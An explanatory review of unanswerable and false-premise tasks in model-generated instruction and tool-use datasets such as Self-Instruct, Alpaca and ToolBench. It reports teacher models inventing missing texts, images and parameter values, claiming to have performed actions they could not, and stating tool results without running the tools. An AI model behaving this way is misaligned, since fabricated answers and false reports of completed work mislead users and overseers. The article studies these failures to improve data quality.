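# Unanswerable, ill-posed and false-premise tasks in model-generated instruction data

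## What makes a task unanswerable, and how such tasks enter generated data

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not yet make it a dependable assistant. They then train it on instruction data, which consists of tasks paired with responses, such as a request to translate a sentence and its translation. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts.

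People wrote much of the early instruction data by hand. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research groups cannot afford to do that at scale. It has become common to have a language model write the data. The model that writes the tasks, the responses or both is called the teacher, and the model trained on the result is called the student. The same model can be both.

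A task is unanswerable if it has no correct substantive response given the inputs, tools and knowledge available to the model. A teacher can write such a task and then answer it anyway. If the teacher lacks the needed information and confidently invents content in its place, the response is a confabulation. An abstention instead withholds a definite answer and explains what is missing, impossible or mistaken. Abstaining on a task that the model could have completed is over-abstention.

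### A generic pipeline

Many later pipelines vary a recipe that Wang, Kordi and colleagues published in *Self-Instruct* (2022). It starts from a pool of 175 example tasks that they and their labmates wrote. To get new tasks, a script draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated in earlier rounds, and puts them in a numbered list for the teacher model to continue. The list contains only instructions. One of the human-written ones is "Select the oldest person from the list", and when the script draws it, the prompt includes no list of people. The teacher therefore imitates tasks that are missing the material they refer to.

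Next the teacher writes any input the new task needs, and then the response. This often works well. If the task is to extract country names from a paragraph, the teacher can write the paragraph and include it in the prompt, so the task can be answered. But the teacher can't write a substitute for a photograph or a live web page. Wang and colleagues also allow tasks with no input, since some, such as "write an essay about school safety", need none, so a blank input field no longer means that something is missing.

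The fourth step is filtering. A new instruction enters the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there. Other rules drop instructions that are too long or too short and responses that only repeat the input. Only one rule bears on whether the task can be done, and it drops instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph". This rule is a crude answerability filter, meaning a rule or model that removes tasks before training if they are judged unanswerable (called a "solvability filter" in papers on mathematics). It would catch "describe this picture" but miss "describe the attached scan". The last step is to fine-tune the student on what remains. In Alpaca, a well-known dataset from this family, the remaining data included summaries of web pages written without opening the pages.

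Newer pipelines can introduce unanswerable tasks in other ways. Some ask the teacher to make existing problems harder. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) gives such a prompt for school mathematics, which tells the teacher to change the names, objects, quantities and durations and to add one to three operations. The prompt requires the result to be "reasonable", but a teacher that changes every number can easily break a relation that made the original problem consistent. Other pipelines have the teacher write questions about a source text. *Self-Foveate* (2025) acknowledges that some of these questions cannot be answered from the text, and its pipeline sends them back to the teacher for rewriting over several rounds.

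Unanswerable tasks matter mainly because teacher models often answer them instead of abstaining. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images, with the images removed. On average, the models described visual details of the absent image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind common in evaluation raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Data pipelines also add instructions to their questions, so the 60% figure is probably too low to plan with.

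### Kinds of unanswerable task

The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an image or other medium | "Which bird is singing in this recording?" | The recording, and a model that can process sound |
| Needs web access | "Open the museum's website and list its ticket prices." | A browser, or the text of the page in the prompt |
| Needs current information | "Who is leading the Tour de France this morning?" | A search tool or a news report |
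| Lacks its input | "Correct the grammar in the following paragraph." (Nothing follows.) | The paragraph |
| Contradicts itself | "A rectangle has sides of 3 cm and 5 cm and an area of 20 cm². How long is its diagonal?" | A different problem |
| Rests on a false premise | "Why did Norway abolish its monarchy in 1987?" | Nothing; Norway still has a monarchy |

The tasks with the missing paragraph and the impossible rectangle are ill-posed, which means the information in them is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. The question about Norway is clearly worded but is based on a false premise, an assumption that is untrue.

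Researchers classify unanswerable tasks differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models abstain when they should, uses six groups. Four resemble rows of the table: false premises, stale information, missing context and unclear intent. The other two cover questions with no agreed answer and questions that depend on personal opinion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives a finer list for mathematics, describing problems that researchers deliberately spoiled by deleting a key fact, making it ambiguous, imposing unrealistic conditions, adding unrelated objects or removing the question.

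A very small change can make a task unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) takes solvable linguistic puzzles, in which the solver infers the rules of a language from a few examples, and makes them unanswerable by deleting a single example from each. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a filter based on topic, length or vocabulary has almost no basis for separating them.

### Unanswerable for whom?

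Nobody can find the diagonal of the impossible rectangle, but a person with a browser can find the museum's ticket prices in half a minute. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, makes this distinction in its notation. Answerability, *a*(*x*), depends only on the query, while confidence, *c*(*x*, *y*), depends on the query and the response for a particular model. If either is zero, the system should abstain.

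Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, study the second sort of case. They list what a model that reads and writes only text and has no tools cannot do: act in the physical world ("Change my car tire"), act in digital environments ("Book a flight for me"), handle anything other than text, or perform tasks that presuppose a conscious self. Questions about recent events fall under digital environments because answering them takes an online search. The list depends on the model's configuration, since a model with a browser and a means of payment could book the flight but still could not change the tire.

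A task about a recording is also unanswerable for every model if the recording was never attached, but only for models that can't process audio if it was. Kirichenko and colleagues count certain questions about current facts as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, so the same question can be answerable for a new model and unanswerable for last year's.

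This matters for instruction data because the teacher and student may have access to different information. Suppose a teacher with a browser gets the question about ticket prices, opens the site and reports the prices correctly. The pipeline saves the question and the final response but discards the page. A student without a browser then trains on a correct response that can't be derived from the prompt, so the pair demonstrates stating prices without a source.

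*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of methods where the teacher sees more than the student, gives a test for such cases. The teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have at test time, and harmful if the student must presuppose or memorise it. The test comes from robotics, where an agent that knew the exact layout of a street scene taught a second agent to drive with only a camera. This worked because the camera image contained what the first agent knew. The ticket prices fail the test unless the pipeline copies the page's text into the prompt.

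Sometimes the tool exists but does not run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 failed runs of proprietary models that contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer together, so the software ended the run before the tool could start, and the answer stated the result the model expected. The interface was a large part of the cause. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs under this setup and in 93.5% under its native one. Training data collected through such an interface contains invented results for tasks that looked feasible.

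### Why a better response does not repair the example

Generated data also contains many ordinary errors, which can be corrected. If the task is 17 × 6 and the response is 112, changing the response to 102 fixes the example. The rectangle problem has no correct answer to substitute. The two sides give a diagonal of about 5.83 cm, but the area rules those sides out, so any number the teacher writes contradicts part of the problem. A stronger teacher does not help if it only adds a more persuasive derivation.

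Quality control that checks only responses therefore misses faults in the task, and can make the problem worse. The labelling prompt in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) has a model check a draft answer and return three fields: whether the draft is correct, a "verified answer" for use in training, and a reason. If the draft is wrong, the labeller must supply the correct answer instead. The labeller could write "this cannot be done" in the answer field, but the instructions don't mention that option, and an invented answer that goes through this step is labelled "verified".

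An unanswerable example can be fixed by supplying the missing input, removing the contradiction, or replacing the response with an abstention. It can also be deleted. Supplying facts does not fix a false premise. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022) describes questions that became unanswerable when researchers deleted entries from a database, and restoring those entries makes all of them answerable again. The paper treats false-premise questions separately, with the example "C. Manning works at which European University?" Adding entries does not make this question answerable, because Manning has no European employer.

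### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters, written *θ*, so as to lower a number called the loss. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* that consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Given the prompt and the response so far, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it assigns to the token in the data, the larger the loss. *Foundations of Large Language Models* explains that the prompt's own tokens contribute zero to the loss, so the loss does not measure whether the prompt made sense.

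The loss formula also has no term for truth. If a response has four tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is 4 × ln 2, or about 2.77. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.42. These figures are the same whether the tokens report a real ticket price or one the teacher made up. In one respect, invented details may even have more influence, because each update pushes up the score of the token in the data in proportion to one minus its current probability, and the student is unlikely to have predicted an arbitrary name or price.

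A student cannot predict arbitrary details, though, so what does it learn from them? Let *r* be the information that only the teacher had, such as the text of the web page, and *q*(*y* | *x*, *r*) the teacher's distribution over responses. Averaged over many examples, the student's loss is lowest when

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid x}\left[\,q(y \mid x, r)\,\right]$$

that is, when the student reproduces the average of what the teacher would have written over all the pages it might have read. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this for a related method, in which a model trains on its own attempts while a better-informed copy of it scores them token by token. The result carries over to supervised fine-tuning, since the two objectives then differ only by a term that the student cannot influence. Some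 loss always remains. It equals the information about *r* that the teacher's response carries and the prompt does not.

The student writes each response by sampling from this average. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning is another name for training on demonstrations) points out that this is equivalent to guessing the hidden information first and then writing as if one had observed it. Each response is therefore as confident as the teacher's, and the uncertainty shows only across many samples, where one gives the ticket price as 12 euros and the next as 15.

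This argument concerns the optimum of a formula, but real fine-tuning stops well short of that optimum and uses data where most tasks are fine. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already raised a version of the worry. He said that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it does not know teaches it to make answers up, and that the problem persists when another model writes the data. Experiments are needed to show whether a modest share of unanswerable tasks is enough to teach confabulation beyond the particular responses in the data, and how well the remedies work. An answerability filter can remove only the unanswerable tasks it recognises. Abstention responses are easy to teach because they go through the same loss as all other responses, but the student may also abstain on tasks it could have done.

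## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: summaries of web pages nobody opened

Self-Instruct begins every example with the instruction. For most tasks, the teacher then writes an input, followed by a response. The teacher doesn't have to show that the instruction can be carried out, and no step lets it mark a task as impossible. If the instruction mentions an article, the teacher is supposed to make one up afterwards, but the example gets a response even if the teacher doesn't.

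### How the prompts lead to an answer

The teacher was the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It had been trained to continue text but not to follow or refuse instructions, so its output depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues wrote two prompts for producing inputs and responses, one for classification tasks, where the answer comes from a small fixed set of labels, and one for all other tasks.

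The general prompt contains six worked tasks, such as sorting a list or converting a temperature, and each ends in a completed answer. The prompt also allows GPT-3 to write the output directly if a task needs no further input. GPT-3 can therefore answer with or without first writing an input, but the prompt has no example of a task being rejected.

The classification prompt reverses the order, so that GPT-3 writes a label first and then an input to match. Wang and colleagues did this because GPT-3 produced unbalanced inputs when it wrote them first. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. The reversal corrects the imbalance, but it also means that GPT-3 chooses the answer before the input exists.

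Some of the human-written tasks can cause the same problem. "Return the SSN number for the person" is simple extraction if it comes with a document containing a US social security number, but otherwise it has no answer. Another seed task asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. This is the closest the prompts come to abstention, but "unknown" is one of three labels in a fact-checking exercise, not a response GPT-3 could use elsewhere.

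The finished dataset has 82,439 examples, and 35,878 of them (44%) have an empty input field. Many of these need no input, but the pipeline doesn't check for those that do, such as a request to sort a list that was never provided.

### Invalid examples

One Self-Instruct author reviewed 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and every field was valid in 54%. With a sample this small, the true share of invalid instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. More importantly, none of these percentages is the share of unanswerable tasks, because unanswerable tasks appear under all three headings in the invalid examples that Wang and colleagues published.

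In one task, several people attend an interview, someone records their answers as numbers, and the model must identify the person with the highest salary. GPT-3 invented the data: Person 1 has the numbers 2 to 6, Person 2 has 7 to 11, and so on up to Person 6, who has 27 to 31. Nothing indicates which number is a salary, or whether any of them is. The reviewer accepted the instruction but rejected the input and the output. The task is close to answerable, because Person 6 has the largest number in every position and would be the right answer if everyone's salary were in the same position. Adding one label to the input would have fixed the task. GPT-3 responded "Highest salary", which names nobody, so this is a failure to answer rather than a confabulation.

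Another instruction reads "Find out if you have any friends who like to play football or chess." GPT-3 responded with a short piece of Python code that checks a stored list of friends for anyone who likes either game. The code makes no false claim about the world, but it assumes a list that does not exist. The reviewer rejected the instruction and accepted the output. "What is your salary?" drew similar code, but the reviewer accepted that instruction and rejected the output. The two examples therefore count as different kinds of error, although both instructions presuppose a personal life that a language model does not have.

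The clearest confabulation is the response to "Find out what the author's attitude towards working part-time is," an instruction with no accompanying text. GPT-3 wrote its own paragraph in favour of part-time work, then concluded that the author seemed to be positive. The reviewer faulted the missing input but marked the output as correct. If the paragraph had been in the input field, this would be an ordinary reading exercise. Instead, the example trains the student model to invent a missing text and then report on it. Another instruction asks for a story built from a given list of words but includes no list. GPT-3 wrote a long story about people leaving their planet, and the reviewer accepted it.

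The review therefore gives only a loose upper bound on the share of unanswerable tasks. If the reviewer caught every unanswerable task, the share is at most 46%, the proportion of examples with at least one invalid field.

### Do faulty examples still help?

Wang and colleagues argue that most faulty examples are still in the correct format or partly correct, and so give useful guidance on how to follow instructions. Their main result supports this in general. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the whole dataset, faults included, and its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen language tasks. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should. An example with the wrong content can still teach such a model to address the request and then stop.

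The argument is much weaker for unanswerable tasks because it relies on the format being right. A mistaken temperature conversion is still a number with a unit, as a correct one would be. The part-time example also has the wrong format, because a good response to that prompt would ask for the text. Any format the student learns from this example is therefore the wrong one.

The paper's tests were also unlikely to expose the damage. One uses 119 existing language tasks, the other uses 252 instructions that the authors wrote for it, and both compare the student's responses with reference answers. The tasks normally include the material they need, so a student that invents missing texts loses few points.

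In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept all the instructions and inputs but had a stronger model, a later version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, rewrite every response. The student trained on the new responses did 10% better in human evaluation, so response quality matters. But the stronger model didn't have the missing texts either. It may have abstained on those tasks or invented something more fluent, and we can't tell which from an overall score.

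In the other experiment they varied the amount of data, and the improvement almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the total. This seems to weaken the case for keeping faulty examples.

A developer could discard a fifth of the instructions as suspect and still have about 42,000, so losing whatever signal the faulty ones carry would matter little.

### Alpaca and its prompt

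*Alpaca* (2023), an announcement from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, applies the Self-Instruct method with a better teacher. It trains a student model on 52,000 examples generated by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. The announcement lists text-davinci-003 among the models that can generate false information.

The group also simplified the pipeline. According to a mirror of the project's documentation, GitLink's *stanford alpaca*, the teacher produced 20 instructions at a time, with one example for each. *Donkii* (2023), a study of whether software can find errors in instruction data, adds that the teacher's prompt contained complete examples and asked for new ones. The teacher thus wrote the instruction, input and response together, so no other program or person could examine the task before the response was written.

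The Stanford group tried to prevent impossible tasks. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, a software developer's blog post, reproduces the prompt they used. The group told the teacher that a GPT language model should be able to complete each instruction. For example, the teacher should not ask for visual or audio output, and it should not ask the assistant to set a reminder or wake the user at 5pm, because the assistant cannot perform any action. Neither example covers inputs the assistant would have to receive, such as a photograph or the contents of a web page.

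The data contain both kinds of failure. Volunteers later corrected the dataset and published the result as Alpaca-Cleaned, and its dataset card gives examples of the errors they found. In one, the input is the URL of a BBC news page, and the response is a summary of protests in Belarus. The teacher model had no browser, so it could not have read the page. Even if the page was about Belarus, the student model would see only a URL followed by a summary, and would learn to summarize articles it has not read.

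Another example has the placeholder "Picture Attached" instead of a picture, and the answer is the single word "Triangle", with no sign of doubt. This may be more harmful than it looks, because a student model can easily learn to name a common shape whenever someone mentions a picture. The third example asks for a larger font size, and the teacher model responds that the size has been increased, although there was no document to change. The prompt had explicitly ruled out actions, but the teacher model wrote the task anyway.

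Text-davinci-003 did not always claim to have completed an impossible task. A copy of the original data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes the instruction "Render a 3D model of a house". The response is a marker meaning "no output" and the statement "This type of instruction cannot be fulfilled by a GPT model". So the model could sometimes recognise a forbidden task, but only after writing it. Training on Alpaca therefore teaches the student model to decline some impossible tasks and report success on others. NVIDIA later deliberately wrote responses that decline such tasks for its Nemotron-4 340B model.

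The volunteers who produced Alpaca-Cleaned corrected examples both by hand and with rules. To check such corrections, *Donkii* took 300 Alpaca examples that do not appear in the cleaned version and matched each with the most similar cleaned example. Three authors then judged whether one of the two was clearly better because the other contained an error, without knowing which dataset either came from. A pair counted only if all three agreed after discussion. This method avoids assuming that a "cleaned" example must be an improvement, but it does not distinguish an invented news summary from an arithmetic slip, since it treats both as errors.

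### What a keyword filter catches

The table applies Self-Instruct's keyword filter to some tasks from the two datasets and some invented ones. The filter is run with the three words that Self-Instruct names, "image", "picture" and "graph".

| Instruction | Source | Filter's decision | Can a text-only model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name the animal in this picture." | Invented | Removes | No |
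| "Who painted the picture known as *Guernica*?" | Invented | Removes | Yes |
| "Prove that every tree is a bipartite graph." | Invented | Removes | Yes |
| "Render a 3D model of a house" | Alpaca | Keeps | No |
| "Find out what the author's attitude towards working part-time is." | Self-Instruct | Keeps | Not without the text |
| "Summarise the article at this address." | Invented | Keeps | No |

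The filter handles only the first task correctly. It wrongly removes the question about Picasso and the exercise in graph theory, where a "graph" is a network of points and lines, and it keeps three tasks that a text-only model cannot complete as given. It also checks only instructions, so it misses a placeholder like "Picture Attached" in the input field.

A longer list of words would catch more unanswerable tasks but would also remove more valid ones. One valid instruction in Self-Instruct asks how to create an app that identifies plants from photos. GPT-3 gave a sensible outline, from building a database of plants to displaying the name on the screen. The filter would have removed this task if the list had included "photos", or if the instruction had said "pictures". Adding "website" to the list would catch requests to read a site, but also requests for help building one.

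Answerability usually depends on how the instruction and the input fit together. "Sort the given list" can be answered only if the input contains a list, but the instruction has the same words either way. Rules that check both fields can do better. A rule could flag examples in which the instruction asks for a summary and the input is only a web address. It would have caught the BBC example without flagging a request to extract the domain name from an address. But somebody has to think of each pattern in advance, and nobody would have anticipated the interview with six unlabelled rows of numbers.

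### Two pipelines from 2026

Developers can now have a capable model read each task, which should solve much of this problem, depending on what they ask the model to judge.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* describes a pipeline in which the student model writes new questions, mostly in mathematics and science. In each of five rounds, the student produces 2,000 candidates, and the pipeline selects up to 500 for labelling by a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. The pipeline samples ten answers per question and measures how much their meanings differ, giving more weight to answers to which the student assigns higher probability. It keeps questions between the 20th and 80th percentiles of this measure. The idea is that a question is uninformative if the answers nearly all agree, while extreme disagreement suggests that it is too hard for the student.

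This selection could remove some unanswerable questions by accident, since a student that makes up a different number each time will give answers that disagree a lot. An ambiguous question with two reasonable readings is harder to filter out because it would produce two clusters of plausible answers, just as a good question at the edge of the student's ability does. The measure cannot distinguish the two kinds of question, so both go on to the labeller.

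The labeller has no field for rejecting a question, since all three of its output fields concern the draft answer and its correction. It could still write an abstention as the verified answer, but the prompt discourages this by asking for an answer that is "directly responsive to the instruction". A fourth field for the validity of the question would let the pipeline delete examples with invalid questions and let its developers count them.

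The paper's results suggest that even a competent answer checker does not make up for weaknesses in the tasks. The researchers trained student models on data generated with Self-Instruct and verified by the same labeller. For all five base models, average accuracy was lower than with human-written data alone, for example 43.9% against 44.55% for Llama-3-8B. The gaps are small, and the experiment does not separate the effect of invalid questions from that of dull or repetitive ones.

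Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, let their models reject questions at two stages. They start from about 14 million questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and at that stage a model already discards questions that the source facts do not support. A teacher model then combines facts from groups of three related questions to write new ones. The target is five, but the prompt permits fewer and tells the teacher to abandon a question that repeatedly fails its checks, an option GPT-3 did not have in 2022.

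DeepSeek V3.2, the teacher model that wrote the questions, and Qwen3.5 judge the results. They first discard questions whose wording contains the answer, questions with purely subjective answers, and answers that are certainly wrong. They then score the rest out of 12 on five criteria, one of which, worth up to two points, is the logic of the question itself. A zero on that criterion excludes the question regardless of its other scores. The remaining questions need an average total of at least eight points from the two judges.

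The examples in the judges' prompt show what this is meant to catch. One question, scored zero for logic, asks for the year obtained by adding a maximum number of "stowable people" to the number of floors in a west wing. Another says that an artist won an award in the same decade that a lunar programme ended, and asks for the year of the award. This question is also unanswerable, because a decade does not determine a year, but it gets its zero for lack of specificity. The pipeline removes questions with either kind of zero, while a keyword filter would have kept both of these.

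A question that scores one for logic can still pass, and the prompt's examples of that score include a puzzle about which game had significant rule changes in the decade when a certain politician entered Parliament. Many games could fit. The judges also let an answer through to scoring if they cannot tell whether it is correct. The prompt illustrates this with "What was the population of a small town in 1987?" and the answer 12,453. The question doesn't name the town, so it is ill-posed and the precise figure has no basis. The judges might well reject it later for being vague, but in the first check they treat it as a fact that is hard to look up.

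In one run, Li and colleagues found quality defects in 834,624 of 2,161,357 generated examples, or 39%. Most were faulty questions or faulty answers, so the figure is not a rate of unanswerable tasks, but it shows how much bad material a 2026 pipeline can generate before filtering. Removing the filter lowered the student's average accuracy on six tests of factual knowledge from 22.8% to 21.7%. That difference reflects all the filter's criteria together, and the check on question logic may account for little of it. The graders recorded incorrect answers and unattempted questions separately, but accuracy counted only correct answers, so it would not have risen if the student had abstained instead of confabulating.

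## ToolBench and ToolAlpaca: requests the available tools cannot meet

Tools make many otherwise unanswerable tasks answerable. With a browser, for example, a model could have read the BBC page that Alpaca's teacher summarised without opening. But a model can use only the functions it has, and most functions need certain details from the user, so it still can't complete some requests. Datasets that teach tool use contain many such requests.

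An example in such a dataset consists of a request in ordinary language, a list of software functions (APIs) and a reference sequence of calls to those functions. The list gives each function's purpose and required inputs (parameters). If the request is "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" and the list includes a weather function that takes a city and a date, the reference sequence calls that function with Lisbon and tomorrow's date. The student learns to reproduce the calls and to write an answer from what the functions return.

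### How ChatGPT wrote the requests

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench, which covers 16,464 real functions from the online marketplace RapidAPI. A script sampled a few functions and gave ChatGPT their documentation and three example requests written by experts. ChatGPT then wrote new requests and named the functions each would need. For requests that combine several tools, the script drew two to five tools from the same category or collection, with at most three functions from each tool.

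Generating requests from a sample of functions guarantees that they are about the right subject, but not that the functions can fulfil them. A filter removed requests for which ChatGPT had named a function outside the sample, but it did not test whether the named functions could fulfil the request.

ChatGPT next tried to carry out each request by calling the real functions. It could end an attempt with "Finish with Final Answer" or abstain with "Finish by Giving Up". When it gave up, the search went back and tried another route, and Qin and colleagues kept only the 126,486 successful paths. This filter should have removed many impossible requests, but it also discarded examples of declining one and favoured requests that ChatGPT found some way to answer, even by inventing an input.

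*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) built a smaller dataset of 3,938 examples without running any functions. ChatGPT expanded short descriptions of real tools into full documentation, simulated a user who wrote ten requests per tool, and generated the functions' outputs. GPT-3.5 played the assistant. The simulated user could answer the assistant's questions, so a request with a missing detail could still produce a usable example. But the final filter dropped examples without relevant function calls, so it would have removed any in which the assistant made no call and correctly said that none of the functions could meet the request.

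### An audit of both datasets

In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) checked the ToolBench and ToolAlpaca training sets for errors. They call a request specific if it contains every detail needed to fulfil it, and solvable if the available functions can fulfil it. Annotators judge the two separately, so they are told to accept a request as solvable even if a parameter value is missing. The user can repair an underspecified request, which is ill-posed, by answering a question, but an unsolvable request needs a different set of functions even if it is perfectly worded.

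Iskander and colleagues also check whether the parts of a request belong together, which they call coherence. One ToolBench request, for details of all NBA players and a random Chuck Norris joke, is incoherent but answerable. Their other three criteria are that the reference calls use the right parameter values, cover everything the user asked for and include nothing redundant.

In one underspecified request, the user asks about "a famous actor's career" without naming the actor, and wants the actor's best-known titles, where to stream them and some interesting facts. The functions may well be able to look all of this up for any actor, but the model would first have to pick one. A good response would ask which actor the user means.

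In one unsolvable example, the user wants to create a temporary email address at example.com and then fetch the latest message sent to it. One available function lists email domains, and the other fetches a message by its ID. Neither can create an address, and the model has no way to find the message's ID because no function lists the messages in an inbox. Asking the user for more detail would not help.

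The third example begins "I need to fetch the current weather conditions for a specific location" and asks for the location's address and coordinates, but never names the location. The request probably mentions a location because ChatGPT's input included a function that takes one. The reference sequence still passes the address "San Francisco" to a geocoding function, which converts addresses into coordinates.

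That invented city is a training target, so the student learns to supply a plausible city when the user hasn't given one. Running the call does not expose the problem, because the function returns the correct coordinates of San Francisco and a weather function would then report the real weather there. The final answer could be accurate but about the wrong place. An empty address would probably have caused an error, so a pipeline that keeps only successful paths favours the invented value.

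The audit also found mistakes that a corrected call would fix. In one, a user asks for a logo for a friend's blog called "The Creative Mind", but the reference call leaves the name blank.

### How common are these requests?

Iskander and colleagues annotated 50 pairs of requests and reference calls from each training set by hand. They used these to test automated checks, which they then ran on all of the training data. The checks used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. When they asked it whether a ToolBench request was specific, it was right 54% of the time and caught only 36% of the underspecified requests. When they instead had it extract the value of each required parameter and mark those it could not find, accuracy rose to 74% and it caught 84% of the underspecified requests. To check solvability, they gave ChatGPT the request and the function documentation and asked for a yes or no with an explanation.

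| Fault flagged by the automated checks | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Request is underspecified | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Request is unsolvable | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Request is incoherent | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Any fault in the request | 47.3% | 27.2% |
| Wrong, missing or invented parameter value in the calls | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Any fault in the request or the calls | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The first two rows can overlap, because a request can be both underspecified and unsolvable. Their totals imply that between 25% and 39% of ToolBench requests, and between 23% and 27% of ToolAlpaca requests, were flagged for at least one of these faults. The figures for parameter values are an imprecise measure of confabulation, because they also include values that ChatGPT left out or copied incorrectly. Such errors were more common when the request was underspecified, but in ToolBench they were also common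 when it was specific.

The checker makes mistakes, and the hand-annotated pairs allow a rough correction. For solvability in ToolBench, its precision was 0.70, meaning that 70% of the requests it flagged really were unsolvable. Its recall was 0.78, meaning that it flagged 78% of the unsolvable ones. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the requests it missed:

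$$18.2\% \times \frac{0.70}{0.78} \approx 16\%$$

The correction is small, but a sample of 50 supports it only very weakly. The published scores imply that the checker flagged ten requests, seven of them correctly, and missed two. The correction therefore depends on nine unsolvable requests, and if the checker had missed one more, the estimate would return to 18.2%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 25%.

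The same calculation for ToolAlpaca raises the estimate from 12.7% to about 19%. This is based on only six unsolvable requests, so the audit can't show which dataset has more. Tang and colleagues had one annotator review 100 ToolAlpaca examples, and the annotator judged 12% of the requests unsolvable.

People also disagree about which requests are solvable. Iskander and colleagues first annotated the same 20 ToolBench examples. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 for solvability and 0.67 for specificity.

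In their largest hand-checked sample, 674 requests from ToolBench's separate test set, annotators found 32.7% unsolvable and 27.6% underspecified. The test set contains only requests, with no reference calls, so it may not have gone through the step that discards requests for which ChatGPT found no successful path. That could explain why unsolvable requests seem more common there than in the training data.

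### Does training on better requests help?

To find out whether these faults matter, Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-7B on ToolBench and Vicuna-7B on ToolAlpaca. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of test requests that a model handled adequately according to ChatGPT. The ToolBench test had 420 requests that annotators had approved or repaired.

A student model trained on 10,000 randomly chosen ToolBench examples passed 35% of the test. Training on 10,000 examples whose requests had not been flagged as faulty raised this to 49%, and also screening the reference calls raised it to 52%. A student trained on 73,000 unfiltered examples, about seven times as many, passed only 45%.

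Iskander and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't depend on human definitions of quality. They showed the untrained model one example, had it attempt seven new requests, and scored the example by how closely the resulting calls matched the correct ones. Choosing examples by this score alone gave a pass rate of 43%, and combining the score with all the other checks gave 54%.

The ToolAlpaca results are much less clear. Pass rates were 48% after training on 2,000 random examples, 52% after training on 2,000 with sound requests, 54% when the calls were sound too, and 56% with the full set of 4,200. The test had only 100 requests, so these differences are well within the margin of error.

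The experiment does not separate the effect of unanswerable requests from that of other faults. The filter on requests also removed incoherent ones, the largest of the three groups in ToolBench, and no student was trained on data filtered only for solvability or only for specificity. Removing underspecified requests tends to remove calls with bad parameter values too, so even the rise from 35% to 49% may partly reflect better calls. Because the ToolBench test contained only approved or repaired requests, it could not show whether a student had become more likely to invent a city that the request left out.

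### Keeping only the solvable requests

ToolBench's original scoring rule made confabulation even harder to see. If the automatic evaluator judged a test request unsolvable, the model passed regardless of what it did. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran part of the test with 200 requests. In one run, the evaluator judged 68 requests unsolvable and only 17 answers successful, yet the pass rate was 50.5%. About two thirds of the passes came from requests judged unsolvable. When the model used a simpler search method on the same 200 requests, the evaluator judged only 23 unsolvable.

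Guo and colleagues replaced this rule with a fixed set of solvable requests. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 judge every test request and, if the paper's wording is taken literally, kept only those that all three called solvable. Under their prompt, the models also had to reject requests with missing or invalid information, so the vote covered part of what Iskander and colleagues call specificity. It reduced the test set from 1,100 requests to 765.

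On a sample that people had labelled, the three judges were right 71% to 82% of the time. That isn't much better than approving every request, which would be right about 70% of the time if the vote's estimate of solvable requests is correct. *CodeTool* (2025) had to filter the surviving requests again, partly because some functions no longer existed or required a subscription. Researchers still use the reduced set, including in *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for tool-using models.

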